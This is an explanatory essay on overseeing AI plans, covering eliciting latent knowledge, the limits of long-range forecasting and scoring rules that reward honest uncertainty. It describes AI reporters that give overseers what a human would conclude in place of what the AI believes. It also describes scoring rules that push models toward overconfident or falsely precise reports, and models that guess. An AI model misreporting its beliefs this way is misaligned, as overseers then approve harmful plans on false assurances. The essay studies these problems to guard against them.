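# Honest AI Reports About Plans Whose Long-Run Effects Are Unknown

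## What can a truthful AI tell an overseer about a plan's distant effects?

In AI oversight, people check what an AI system proposes before the system acts on it. In the simplest arrangement, the AI draws up a plan and an overseer, the person or body in charge, approves or refuses it. The AI often has a far more detailed picture of the plan's consequences than the overseer does, so the overseer has to ask about them. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to answer such questions with what it believes, rather than what people would believe or like to hear. Even if researchers solve this problem, the AI may have no firm belief about what a plan will do thirty years later.

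### The vault and the reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. An AI runs its sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes in what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next if the vault carries them out. The system searches through many sequences for one whose predicted video looks good to people. But the video would still show a diamond if the actions ended with a fake on the pedestal or a false picture in the camera.

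The predictor must represent the swap somewhere in its workings, or it could not have predicted the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output on the same network that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) compares this to a chess program with one output trained to win as white and another as black, both drawing on the same knowledge of chess.

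The goal is to train a reporter that is a "direct translator", which puts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. The risk is that training produces a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that as its answer. The two give identical answers on every case that people can check correctly, so training on those cases may produce either. This is still an open problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method that relies only on feedback about an AI's behavior is certain to produce an honest AI, even if the feedback during training is perfect.

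Suppose, though, that the overseer has a direct translator. What exactly does it translate? In the ELK report the predictor does not settle on one story about the vault. It computes a probability for every combination of facts that fits the video so far and the planned actions. Say (the numbers are invented) that it ends up with three possible histories:

- the diamond stays where it is, 70%
- a thief swaps it for a fake, 20%
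- a thief takes it and feeds the camera an old picture, 10%

The camera shows a diamond in all three histories. A human simulator would therefore report that the diamond is almost certainly safe. The direct translator adds up the probabilities of the histories in which the diamond is really there and reports 70%.

Christiano and colleagues spell out the same procedure in an appendix on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The predictor starts with a probability for each possible history of the whole grid, discards the histories that conflict with its observations, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. To give the probability that a certain object will be at a certain place and time, the honest reporter adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain the matching pattern of cells there and then.

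Nothing in this procedure adds knowledge. If the predictor's probability is spread over many histories, the reporter's answer has to reflect that. According to *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, the whole point of the design is that the reporter looks answers up in the predictor instead of reasoning for itself, and what the predictor lacks, the reporter cannot look up. The ELK report's own test of success is modest in the same way: the system must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another. "I don't know" passes that test whenever the predictor holds nothing better. (For the far future, Christiano and colleagues would have people judge only the near term and leave the rest to successors they trust.)

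Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthful answers, which are true, from honest answers, which the speaker believes. Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy. When the linesmen get an offside call wrong and the referee repeats it, the referee is honest but not truthful. An AI with limited knowledge can always be honest, but nobody can train it to be right about things its evidence does not settle. For an overseer asking about a plan's distant effects, a "truthful AI" therefore means an honest one.

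### A plan whose effects outlast the forecast

The diamond is an easy case because the predictor has already inferred where it is. In a more ordinary case, an AI proposes releasing an imported insect that eats a crop pest. In invented units, success is worth 10, lasting ecological damage is worth −990, and refusing the plan is worth 0. The predictor does well on the first season, including how many insects survive the summer, how many pests they eat, and how much farmers save. It cannot predict what the insects will be eating after thirty years, when the pest has grown scarce and they have spread to places with other plants and prey.

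Australia carried out a plan much like this in 1935, when Queensland's Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations brought cane toads from Hawaii to eat the beetles whose larvae were destroying sugar cane. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads*, the Bureau released 2,400 toads without studying their likely effect on the environment, or even establishing that they would eat the beetles. The toads had no appreciable effect on the beetles, but their poison killed native predators, and they are still spreading west by an estimated 40 to 60 kilometers a year.

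The people who approved the release of cane toads had reasonable grounds, which an article in The Conversation lists: a published scientific paper, international peer review, the backing of the national science body, and the recent success of an imported moth against the prickly-pear cactus. Only one opponent, the retired entomologist Walter Froggatt, went public. The first survey of the harm to native animals came out forty years after the release. The harm was uneven in a way that would have been hard to foresee. *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads* (Pettit, Crowther and colleagues, 2021) reports that one species of monitor lizard collapsed where the toads arrived and had not recovered at most sites after as long as eighty years, while the numbers of another species hardly changed.

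The wording of the overseer's question matters a good deal with payoffs like these. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the AI's best guess, the value it considers most probable. They note that one could also read a question as asking whether the AI has a settled belief, what probability it assigns, or what value it expects on average. Suppose the predictor puts the probability of lasting damage at 5%. Its honest best guess is "no lasting damage", yet the expected value of approving is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 990 = −40, far worse than refusing. The overseer should ask for the probability, because the decision depends on it and the best guess omits it.

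### Calibrated and useless

A single outcome can hardly show that a probability was wrong. If the diamond stays in the vault, a reporter that gave this a 10% chance looks worse than one that gave it 90%, but unlikely things do happen. Probabilities can be checked over many forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if a share *p* of the events it gives probability *p* happen. For example, it rains on about 30 of the 100 days with a 30% forecast. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, writes the general condition as Σ*pᵢ* = Σ*yᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the forecast for event *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. This means the forecasts must add up to the number of events that happen. The definition of calibration above applies this condition separately to each group of equal forecasts.

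As Höltgen points out, calibration lets people know how many events will occur, but not which ones. That is enough for a casino, whose profits don't depend on which customers win. An overseer choosing between plans also needs to know which ones are likely to cause harm. Suppose 5 of 100 proposed insect releases would cause lasting damage. One forecaster knows only this base rate and gives every release a 5% chance of causing such damage, while another can tell most of the harmless releases from the doubtful ones.

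| Forecaster | Stated probability of damage | Plans with this forecast | Of these, plans that do damage | Overseer's better choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 5% | 100 | 5 | Refuse all | 0 |
| Informative | 0% | 90 | 0 | Approve | +900 |
| Informative | 50% | 10 | 5 | Refuse | 0 |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but the first gives the overseer no reason to treat one plan differently from another. Whatever the approval threshold (the highest probability of harm at which a plan still goes ahead), the overseer must approve everything or nothing. Approving everything comes to 95 × 10 − 5 × 990 = −4,000. The second forecaster lets the overseer keep 90 good plans.

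Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* (2022) gives a starker example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster gets each day exactly right, and another always gives a 50% chance of rain. Their calibration scores are practically the same, but only the first forecaster's predictions are informative about which days it will rain. Statisticians call this quality sharpness or refinement.

If the base-rate forecaster knows only the base rate, 5% is its honest estimate for every plan. An AI could be in the same position about the thirtieth year of an insect release and still tell an overseer a lot about the first summer.

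The overseer also can't easily check whether the long-range forecasts are calibrated. Past calibration is decent evidence of future calibration, but only if past and future cases come from the same population. Höltgen calculates that if a forecaster's forecasts run 20 percentage points too high on average over a whole population of cases, fewer than 0.4% of the possible samples of 500 cases would show an average error below 5 points. An overseer might collect the outcomes of 500 first-season forecasts within a few years, but collecting the outcomes of 500 thirty-year forecasts would take at least thirty years. First-season forecasts answer a different kind of question, so a good record on them is weaker evidence that the thirty-year forecasts are calibrated.

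### Five meanings of "I don't know"

Suppose the overseer asks whether the insect will do lasting damage within thirty years, and the reporter answers "I don't know". That answer can be honest in at least five situations, and the overseer can't tell them apart without asking further questions.

The reporter may have a middling probability that rests on good evidence. Nobody can predict the roll of a fair eight-sided die, but there is good reason to give each face a one-in-eight chance. The insect would be similar if 30 of 200 recorded releases of close relatives had done lasting damage. The reporter could then say 15%, and a few more records would barely change that estimate.

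Alternatively, the evidence may not determine a single probability. Under one ecological model, the insect eats only one kind of prey and the risk is 2%. Under another, it can adapt to new prey and the risk is 40%. No observation so far favors either model. If pressed for one figure, this reporter might also say 15%. The overseer can tell the two situations apart by asking for the lowest and highest probabilities that the evidence allows, which are close together given the 200 recorded releases but are 2% and 40% given the rival models.

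Neither figure covers outcomes that the AI has not thought of. Christiano and colleagues describe a vault camera with a hundred software weaknesses that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. The observer never thought of weakness 9, and so never estimated how likely it was to be used. The cane toad's approval had a similar gap, since according to The Conversation nobody understood how toxic the toads would be to the animals that tried to eat them.

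An overseer can usefully ask the AI to list the outcomes it considered and to say how often such lists have missed what later happened. The AI cannot name an outcome it missed, but an outside ecologist who reads the list may spot the gap. The overseer should ask for the list even when the AI sounds sure, because an AI that has overlooked something may well answer confidently and never say "I don't know."

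Sometimes an AI can't answer because the question is ambiguous. Christiano and colleagues contrast a thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake with one who replaces its atoms one at a time, over many years, with other carbon atoms. Whether the second thief has stolen the diamond depends on the definition, and they deliberately exclude such borderline cases from the problem. "Lasting ecological damage" has borderline cases too. If the insect displaces a native beetle and then does the same job in the same fields, whether that is damage also depends on the definition. The overseer can identify these cases by asking whether the AI could answer if it knew everything that will physically happen. If it still couldn't, more research won't help, and the overseer has to ask something more precise, such as whether the native beetle's numbers will be below half of today's.

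Finally, the AI may have all the information it needs but not have finished the calculation. The ELK report models the predictor as a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each one's probabilities depend on its causes. Drawing a random history from such a network is easy, because the computation starts with the first causes and works down, but working back from an observation to the histories that best explain it can be extremely hard. So the overseer should ask whether more computing time, with no new observations, would be likely to change the answer. Friedl and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that an AI makes the best possible use of its model of the world. Real systems don't, and an overseer who overlooks this might pay for years of field studies to learn what another day of computing would have shown.

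A thirty-year forecast about an insect probably has several problems at once: the models disagree, the list of outcomes has gaps, and nobody has said what counts as lasting. It makes sense to define "lasting" and then let the calculation finish, since both take little effort and either may change the range of probabilities that the reporter gives.

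## Why might even a very capable AI be unable to predict the long run?

Even with a clear definition of "lasting" and a finished calculation, what happens with the insect in year thirty will still be uncertain. A more capable AI could greatly reduce the uncertainty that comes from some causes, but hardly reduce the uncertainty that comes from others.

### Errors that keep doubling

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecaster's measurement of the starting state is off by δ, the forecast for a time *t* later is off by about δe^(λ*t*), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. Let Δ be the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful. The forecast reaches that error when δe^(λ*T*) = Δ, and solving for *T* gives the prediction horizon:

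*T* ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Better measurement makes δ smaller, but the horizon depends on the logarithm of δ. Measuring a thousand times more precisely therefore adds ln(1000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to the horizon. If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day, and each thousandfold improvement adds about 20 days.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that errors in forecasts of the insect's population double every year, and that a forecast is useless once it is off by 50%. If the starting count is accurate to 1%, the forecast stays useful for between five and six years. For it to stay useful for thirty years, the count would have to be accurate to about one part in two billion, which is half an insect in a population of a billion.

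A very capable AI might build better instruments and models, but these wouldn't change λ, which is a property of the ecosystem. The AI could intervene, say by culling the insects whenever their numbers rose, but then it would be controlling the population rather than predicting it. Some systems may be even harder to predict than the formula implies. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies of air double much faster than errors in large storms, so that each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before.

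AI models have improved forecasts of hurricane paths. One extra day of warning helps people in a storm's path a great deal, but an overseer asking about a plan's effects in year thirty needs a forecast that reaches much further ahead.

Past the horizon, a forecaster can still use long-run frequencies. Nobody knows whether it will rain on a particular day next July, but records of past Julys give a decent probability. Even if such a forecast is calibrated, an overseer may learn as little from it as from a flat 5% for every insect release. The method also relies on the future resembling the past in the relevant ways, which is a safer assumption for rain than for anything people are actively changing.

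### Inventions and reactions

Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly affects it. Nobody can work out today, by scientific methods, what people will first learn tomorrow, since whoever did so would already know it today. So nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on new knowledge. Popper argued that calculating machines, like scientists, cannot predict their own future results.

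The argument concerns the content of discoveries, so a forecaster could still predict that somebody will solve a certain problem within ten years, without knowing how. A very capable AI could also do something most forecasters can't: make the discovery itself, before anyone else, and forecast what follows from it. But it can't do this with discoveries that are beyond it, and its own successors may make many of those over thirty years.

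*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one by November. Some of the experts Alexander consulted doubt that AI is unusually hard to forecast, but an overseer has to allow for inventions in any case. Within thirty years, somebody might breed a crop that the pest can't eat or find a genetic method of wiping out the imported insect, and either would change the effects of the release.

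People also react to the plan. Farmers who trust the insect may stop spraying, which lets other pests return. A neighboring state may import the insect too, or ban crops from the region. People may also react to forecasts. For example, a warning that the insect will spread west could prompt them to stop it. A more capable AI should be good at predicting ordinary reactions, since farmers' responses to prices and pests follow patterns. Rivals as capable as the AI are much harder for it to predict, because they can model it too and may deliberately act at random. In rock-paper-scissors, even a perfect reasoner wins only a third of the rounds on average against someone who chooses by rolling a die.

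### Missing data and limited computation

Sometimes the relevant facts exist but nobody has collected them. The bureau that released the cane toads could have tested whether they would eat the beetles. A capable AI would probably have noticed the missing information and proposed the test.

Intelligence helps less when there are too few records. Suppose 60 earlier releases of similar insects all proved harmless. If the true rate of lasting damage were 5%, 60 harmless releases in a row would still happen about 5% of the time, since 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046. The record is therefore only just strong enough to count against a rate of 5%. Equally strong evidence against a rate of 1% would take about 300 harmless releases, and the AI can't make up for the missing 240 by analyzing the 60 more cleverly. The AI could look for a different kind of evidence, for example by caging the insect with native plants and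 prey, but that won't show how the insect adapts over thirty years in the wild.

Extra capability helps most directly with limits on computation, because faster hardware and better algorithms let an AI compare more histories and use more detailed models. But some processes can't be predicted much faster than they run. The Game of Life, the grid of cells that Christiano and colleagues use as a model world, runs on a few simple rules, yet people have built working computers inside it. Predicting the grid can therefore be as hard as predicting what an arbitrary program will do, and no method can do that for every program much faster than running it. The real world also contains computers, and in thirty years it may contain many that are more powerful than the AI making the forecast. The AI can't simulate all of them in advance, so it has to approximate.

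### How fast human accuracy falls

These are reasons to expect poor long-range forecasts, but there is little evidence of how poor they are. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for past forecasts of ten years or more to learn from their accuracy. Many were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". A 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in the year 2000 was precise enough, but the two available sources for the true figure differed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

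Forecasters in these exercises rarely gave probabilities. Their forecasts usually had no simple baseline for comparison, so a good record might only mean that the questions were easy. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old forecasts, but it ran into many of the same problems. He knew of no large and varied collection of long-range forecasts that avoided them.

The Good Judgment Project, a series of forecasting tournaments led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, had better data, but most of its questions closed within six months. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Muehlhauser worked, published one of the project's charts of accuracy against time. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants were roughly no better than chance at picking the more likely answer. "Superforecasters", the project's top performers, were still substantially better than chance, and about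 as accurate as at 125 days.

The best evidence on longer horizons comes from *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. By 2022 the researchers could score all the forecasts.

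They used the Brier score, (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The table gives average scores and a baseline, which is the score from forecasting the overall frequency at that horizon for every case. The baseline has an unfair advantage because nobody knew those frequencies in 1988 or 1997.

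| Topic | Horizon | Share of cases that happened | Score of the overall frequency | Non-experts' score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
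| Borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Forecasts on both topics were less accurate over longer periods, and the error grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. The nuclear experts' forecasts were still informative at 25 years. On average, they had given a 72% chance to the countries that did get nuclear weapons and 9% to those that didn't. Experts on borders did no better than anyone else. Based on the rounded scores, the border forecasters' error was about a third lower than the baseline's at five and ten years, but only about an eighth lower at 25.

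The results probably overstate how well people can forecast the long run. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing topics to give the forecasters a chance, and the samples were small. The period was also calm. The nuclear experts thought nuclear war less likely than the non-experts did, and they scored better because there wasn't one. If one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the experts' average score on that question would have been worse than the non-experts' (0.85 against 0.73, where lower is better). This matters to an overseer who worries about rare disasters, because a forecaster who dismisses them will look good unless one happens.

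However, the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country, and they made mistakes that a capable AI could avoid. A constant risk *f* per period compounds to 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T* over *T* periods, so a 1% annual risk becomes 63% over a century. Most people who gave an event at least a 10% chance within five years raised their estimates for 10 and 25 years by less than this formula requires. Part of the human decline in accuracy over longer periods may therefore come from bad arithmetic.

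### What the AI forecasting records cover

AI forecasters now roughly match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The Hindustan Times reported that in September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Metaculus is a platform where people and AI systems forecast current events. It also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within the range of chance (*p* = 0.935). A year earlier they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI agents and skilled human forecasters are now statistically indistinguishable on ForecastBench, another public benchmark.

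All the Metaculus results concern the near future. According to Metaculus, the current season of the Cup runs for about four months, from August 28, 2026 to January 1, 2027. In the spring contest between bots and professionals, every question was due to be settled between January and May 2026. One typical example Metaculus gives is how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

Such results show that an AI can gather evidence, weigh it and turn it into sensible probabilities about as well as the best people can, which should be of some use at any horizon. But a four-month record can't show how quickly accuracy falls over thirty years, and habits that work over a few months may fail over decades. For example, the prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world mostly changes slowly. In Tetlock's border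 questions, someone who always predicted no change would have been right 90% of the time over five years, but only 77% over 25.

Researchers could avoid the wait by giving an AI questions from 1997. But a recent model's training text would include the answers, so a good score would be weak evidence that it can predict. Training a model only on text from before 1997 would avoid this problem but leave it far less to learn from, so a bad score might only show that it was a weaker model.

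An overseer's question is also of a harder type than most tournament questions. Answering "How many vehicles will Tesla deliver?" only requires predicting what will happen, but the overseer wants to compare what will happen if people release the insect with what will happen if they don't. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on such questions, but expected gradual improvement.

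Even a good conditional forecast may not answer the overseer's question. Suppose farmers mostly import insects into places where pests and pesticides have already ruined the local ecology. Then the correct answer to "if they release the insect, will native species decline?" may be yes even if the insect is harmless. To isolate the insect's effect, the AI has to compare places that are alike in every other respect that matters. The institute is studying this kind of forecast with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. They can repeat this as often as they like to see the whole spread of outcomes, which nobody can do with a real place like Queensland.

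### Distant facts that are easier to predict

One could accept all of this and reply that an overseer doesn't need the details. A spectator can easily predict that a chess champion will beat a beginner without being able to predict the moves. Similarly, an AI might be fairly sure that the far stronger side will win a struggle for power, even if it can't say how the struggle will go.

Some outcomes are also permanent. An extinct species stays extinct, so it is at least as likely to be gone in year thirty as in year five. Something similar is true of lock-in, where an arrangement keeps itself in place, as a regime might if it controlled every means of replacing it. If a state of the world really is permanent, part of predicting the long run is predicting whether the world will enter that state in the next few years.

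The political forecasts support this up to a point. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a companion piece to Tetlock's study, compares how well forecasters separated the cases that happened from those that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For nuclear weapons 25 years ahead, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. For borders only five years ahead, the score was 0.86, so the topic mattered more than how far ahead the forecasts looked. Tetlock and colleagues quote one forecaster's rationale for a set of forecasts from 1997. The forecaster was most worried about South Asia and North Korea, believing that sanctions could not overcome nationalism there, and thought North Korea was 5 to 10 years from a bomb. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. The forecaster had relied on lasting facts about which countries could build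 a bomb and what was holding them back.

However, broad outcomes are easy to predict only when they aren't close. If two chess players are evenly matched, the winner may depend on a single move, and then predicting the result is about as hard as predicting the details. Many predictable facts about the distant future also give an overseer no reason to approve or refuse a plan, because they will come about whatever anyone does. The overseer needs to know what difference the plan makes. Philosophers debate whether anyone can know this for the very long run, a problem they call cluelessness.

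In the insect example, some facts about year thirty are easy to predict. If the insect has spread across half a continent by year five and nobody has a way to remove it, it will almost certainly still be there in year thirty. The AI could also rule out regions where winters kill the insect's eggs, unless the climate or the insect changes a lot. Lasting damage is harder to predict because it depends on which native species the insect eats or displaces and whether they recover. Cane toads were bound to persist once they had spread, but nobody could have inferred from this that one species of monitor lizard would collapse while another hardly changed.

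The reporter might therefore give a 99% chance that the insect is still present after thirty years and, using the two rival ecological models from before, a range of 2% to 40% for lasting damage. The first figure makes the second more worrying, because it means nobody could reverse the release if it went wrong. The same kind of reasoning would be reassuring if the plan were to release only sterile insects, because they would be gone within a season or so, and any lasting damage would have to come from what they did in that time.

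## How can an AI be rewarded for reporting its uncertainty honestly?

An overseer can rely on figures such as "99%" or "2% to 40%" only if the AI had no incentive to misreport them, and training can create such an incentive. Developers grade an AI's answers and adjust the system to get better grades, so a grading rule that favors overconfident answers tends to produce an overconfident AI, even if nobody wants one. Researchers have known since the 1950s how to grade a single probability so that forecasters can expect their best grade when they report what they actually believe, but doing the same for a plan's distant effects is much harder.

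### Scores that make honesty pay

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can't expect to do better than by stating its true probability. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse on average. The Brier score, the squared error that Tetlock and colleagues used for political forecasts, is strictly proper. Suppose the AI believes that a plan will cause harm with probability *p* but reports *q*. Its expected loss is

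*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The report has no effect on *p*(1 − *p*), and (*q* − *p*)² is smallest when *q* = *p*.

Under the logarithmic score, the loss is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The expected loss is −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), and its slope with respect to *q* is (*q* − *p*)/(*q*(1 − *q*)). The slope is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when *q* is above it, so the expected loss is again lowest at *q* = *p*. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that developers already use this score to train language models to predict text.

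Some reasonable-looking rules aren't proper. If the loss is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, the expected loss is *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*). For any *p* below 50%, this is smallest at *q* = 0, so an AI that believed the chance of harm was 2% would do best to report 0%.

The table shows what an AI with that 2% belief can expect from different reports.

| Report | Expected Brier loss | Expected logarithmic loss |
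|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0200 | infinite |
| 0.01% | 0.0200 | 0.184 |
| 1% | 0.0197 | 0.102 |
| 2% | 0.0196 | 0.098 |
| 5% | 0.0205 | 0.110 |

An overseer needs to know whether the chance of lasting damage is 2% or 0%, but the Brier score hardly distinguishes the two reports. In the insect example, where success is worth 10 and lasting damage −990, approving the plan has an expected value of −10 if the chance of damage is 2% and +10 if it is zero. Yet if the true chance is 2%, an AI that reports 0% scores on average only 0.0004 worse per forecast than one that honestly reports 2%. It would take nearly 800 graded forecasts for the honest AI's expected lead to reach two standard errors.

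Near 2%, the logarithmic score penalizes small misreports about 25 times as heavily as the Brier score does, but a single surprise can outweigh everything else in a forecaster's record. Developers can also design other scores. Gneiting and Raftery showed in 2007 that every strictly convex function of the probability yields a strictly proper score, and the more sharply the function curves at some probability, the more a small misreport there lowers the expected score. An overseer who worries about rare disasters should therefore want a score whose function curves sharply near zero.

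### Paying for "I don't know"

Most tests of language models ask for an answer rather than a probability, and mark it right or wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this teaches models to guess. A model first learns to imitate a huge body of text, in which some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth of those in the text appear only once. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so a model that always guesses will score higher than one that knows the same facts but admits what it doesn't know.

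Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time. They want the designers of the main AI tests to change how they grade answers, because adding a few tests for made-up answers wouldn't offset the many that reward guessing.

Their alternative is to state a confidence threshold *t* with each question. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*). An AI that is right with probability *p* gains on average by answering if

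*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0

which simplifies to *p* > *t*. With *t* = 0.9, an error costs 9 points. An AI that is 95% sure can expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points from answering, while one that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 and should abstain. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use the same rule on a different scale, with 1 − *t* for a correct answer and −*t* for an error. They note that it gives a model an incentive to abstain at the right times but doesn't ensure that the model knows how likely it is to be right.

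The threshold has to match the stakes. If an AI is asked at *t* = 0.9 whether the insect will do lasting damage and it puts the risk at 5%, it should answer "no", even though refusing the plan is far better at that risk. At *t* = 0.99, an error loses 99 points, the same ratio as 990 to 10, so the AI should answer "no" only if the risk is below 1%, which is exactly when approving the plan is better than refusing it.

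"I don't know" would then cover every risk from 1% to 99%. The overseer can narrow that range by asking again at other thresholds, but asking at every threshold amounts to asking for the probability. Allowing the AI to answer "I don't know" makes more sense for questions with many possible answers, such as which native species the insect will eat first.

### Forecasts that nobody can grade in time

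All these rules need an outcome, and developers will have replaced the AI long before year thirty.

One response is to grade a short-run prediction in place of the long-run one. Suppose the AI gives a 10% chance that the insect will start eating native beetles within two years. It puts the risk of lasting damage at 40% if that happens and 2% if it doesn't, for an overall risk of 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2% = 5.8%. After two years the overseer can grade the 10%, but not the 40% or the 2%. If the 2% should have been 10%, the overall risk was really 13%, but the error would not lower the AI's grade.

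The overseer could instead compare today's thirty-year forecast, *q*, with a forecast, *r*, that a different, better-informed AI makes in two years. A loss of (*q* − *r*)² is lowest on average when *q* equals the forecast that the first AI expects the second to make. If the first AI trusts the second to be calibrated and better informed, this expected forecast is its own current probability. But if both AIs have overlooked the same danger, they will agree and the first will score well. The same AI shouldn't make both forecasts, because it could score perfectly by never changing its forecast.

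An overseer can also check the AI's answers against each other. The chance of lasting damage by year thirty can't be lower than the chance of the same damage by year five, and the chances of damage and no damage must add up to 100%. Suppose an AI puts damage at 5% and, asked separately, puts no damage at 85%. Its total Brier loss on the two questions will be 1.625 if there is damage and 0.025 if there isn't. Raising both figures by 5 points, to 10% and 90%, would make them consistent and lower the loss by 0.005 in either case, so the overseer can deduct that much immediately.

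*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes building this kind of check into training. The AI would learn from a fixed set of data and be penalized when the probabilities it gives conflict with one another. Such checks can expose bad arithmetic, like that of the political forecasters who didn't raise their estimates enough for longer periods. But they can't expose ignorance, because an AI that gave every kind of lasting damage a 0% chance in every year would pass them all.

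Finally, developers can grade the AI on thousands of questions that are answered early and hope that what it learns carries over to long-run questions. Bengio and colleagues assume that anything the AI predicts about the future works by the same causal mechanism as something in the past, which would help justify this approach. The assumption is plausible for the insect's digestion or its tolerance of frost. It is much less helpful for inventions and political reactions, where the past may contain a similar mechanism but too few cases to learn it from. An AI that states its true probability only when the answer will soon be known would also get the same grades on short-run questions as one that always does so.

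Stand-ins are probably the most useful of these methods because they test the AI against new facts about the plan itself. The overseer should choose stand-ins whose results would change the long-run forecast a lot. In this example, a good choice is whether the insect eats native beetles in its first two years, because the answer separates a 40% risk from a 2% risk.

### Why honest ranges are hard to reward

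When the evidence doesn't determine a single probability, the honest report is a range such as "2% to 40%". Training an AI on the average of the Brier losses at the range's two ends would teach it to replace honest ranges with falsely precise numbers, because reporting the midpoint, 21%, would lower its loss by 0.0361 whether or not the damage occurs.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no real-valued score is strictly proper for ranges of probabilities. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove a version with two main conditions. The score must depend only on the report and the outcome, with no randomness, and an honest report must do at least as well as any other under every probability in the AI's range. Only scores that give every report the same grade meet these conditions.

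A simple case shows why a strictly proper score is impossible. An AI with no idea about the risk should report "0% to 100%". For this to be its best report, the range must score at least as well as "2%" under every probability it contains, including 2%. But then an AI that believes the risk is 2% can do just as well by reporting "0% to 100%", so it has no incentive to be precise. Singh and colleagues say that Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2015) and Schoenfield (2017) reached related results for scores that vary continuously with the report.

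Singh and colleagues get around the theorem by tying the AI's reward to the result of the overseer's decision. The overseer weights the probabilities in the reported range, chooses the best action under those weights, and gives the AI a share of the resulting benefit. If the AI knew that the overseer always planned for the worst case, it could report "40%" alone and get the same reward. So the overseer draws the weights at random after the report, from a distribution in which every weighting is possible. If the AI left out either end of the range, the overseer would then sometimes choose a worse action, and the AI's reward would be smaller.

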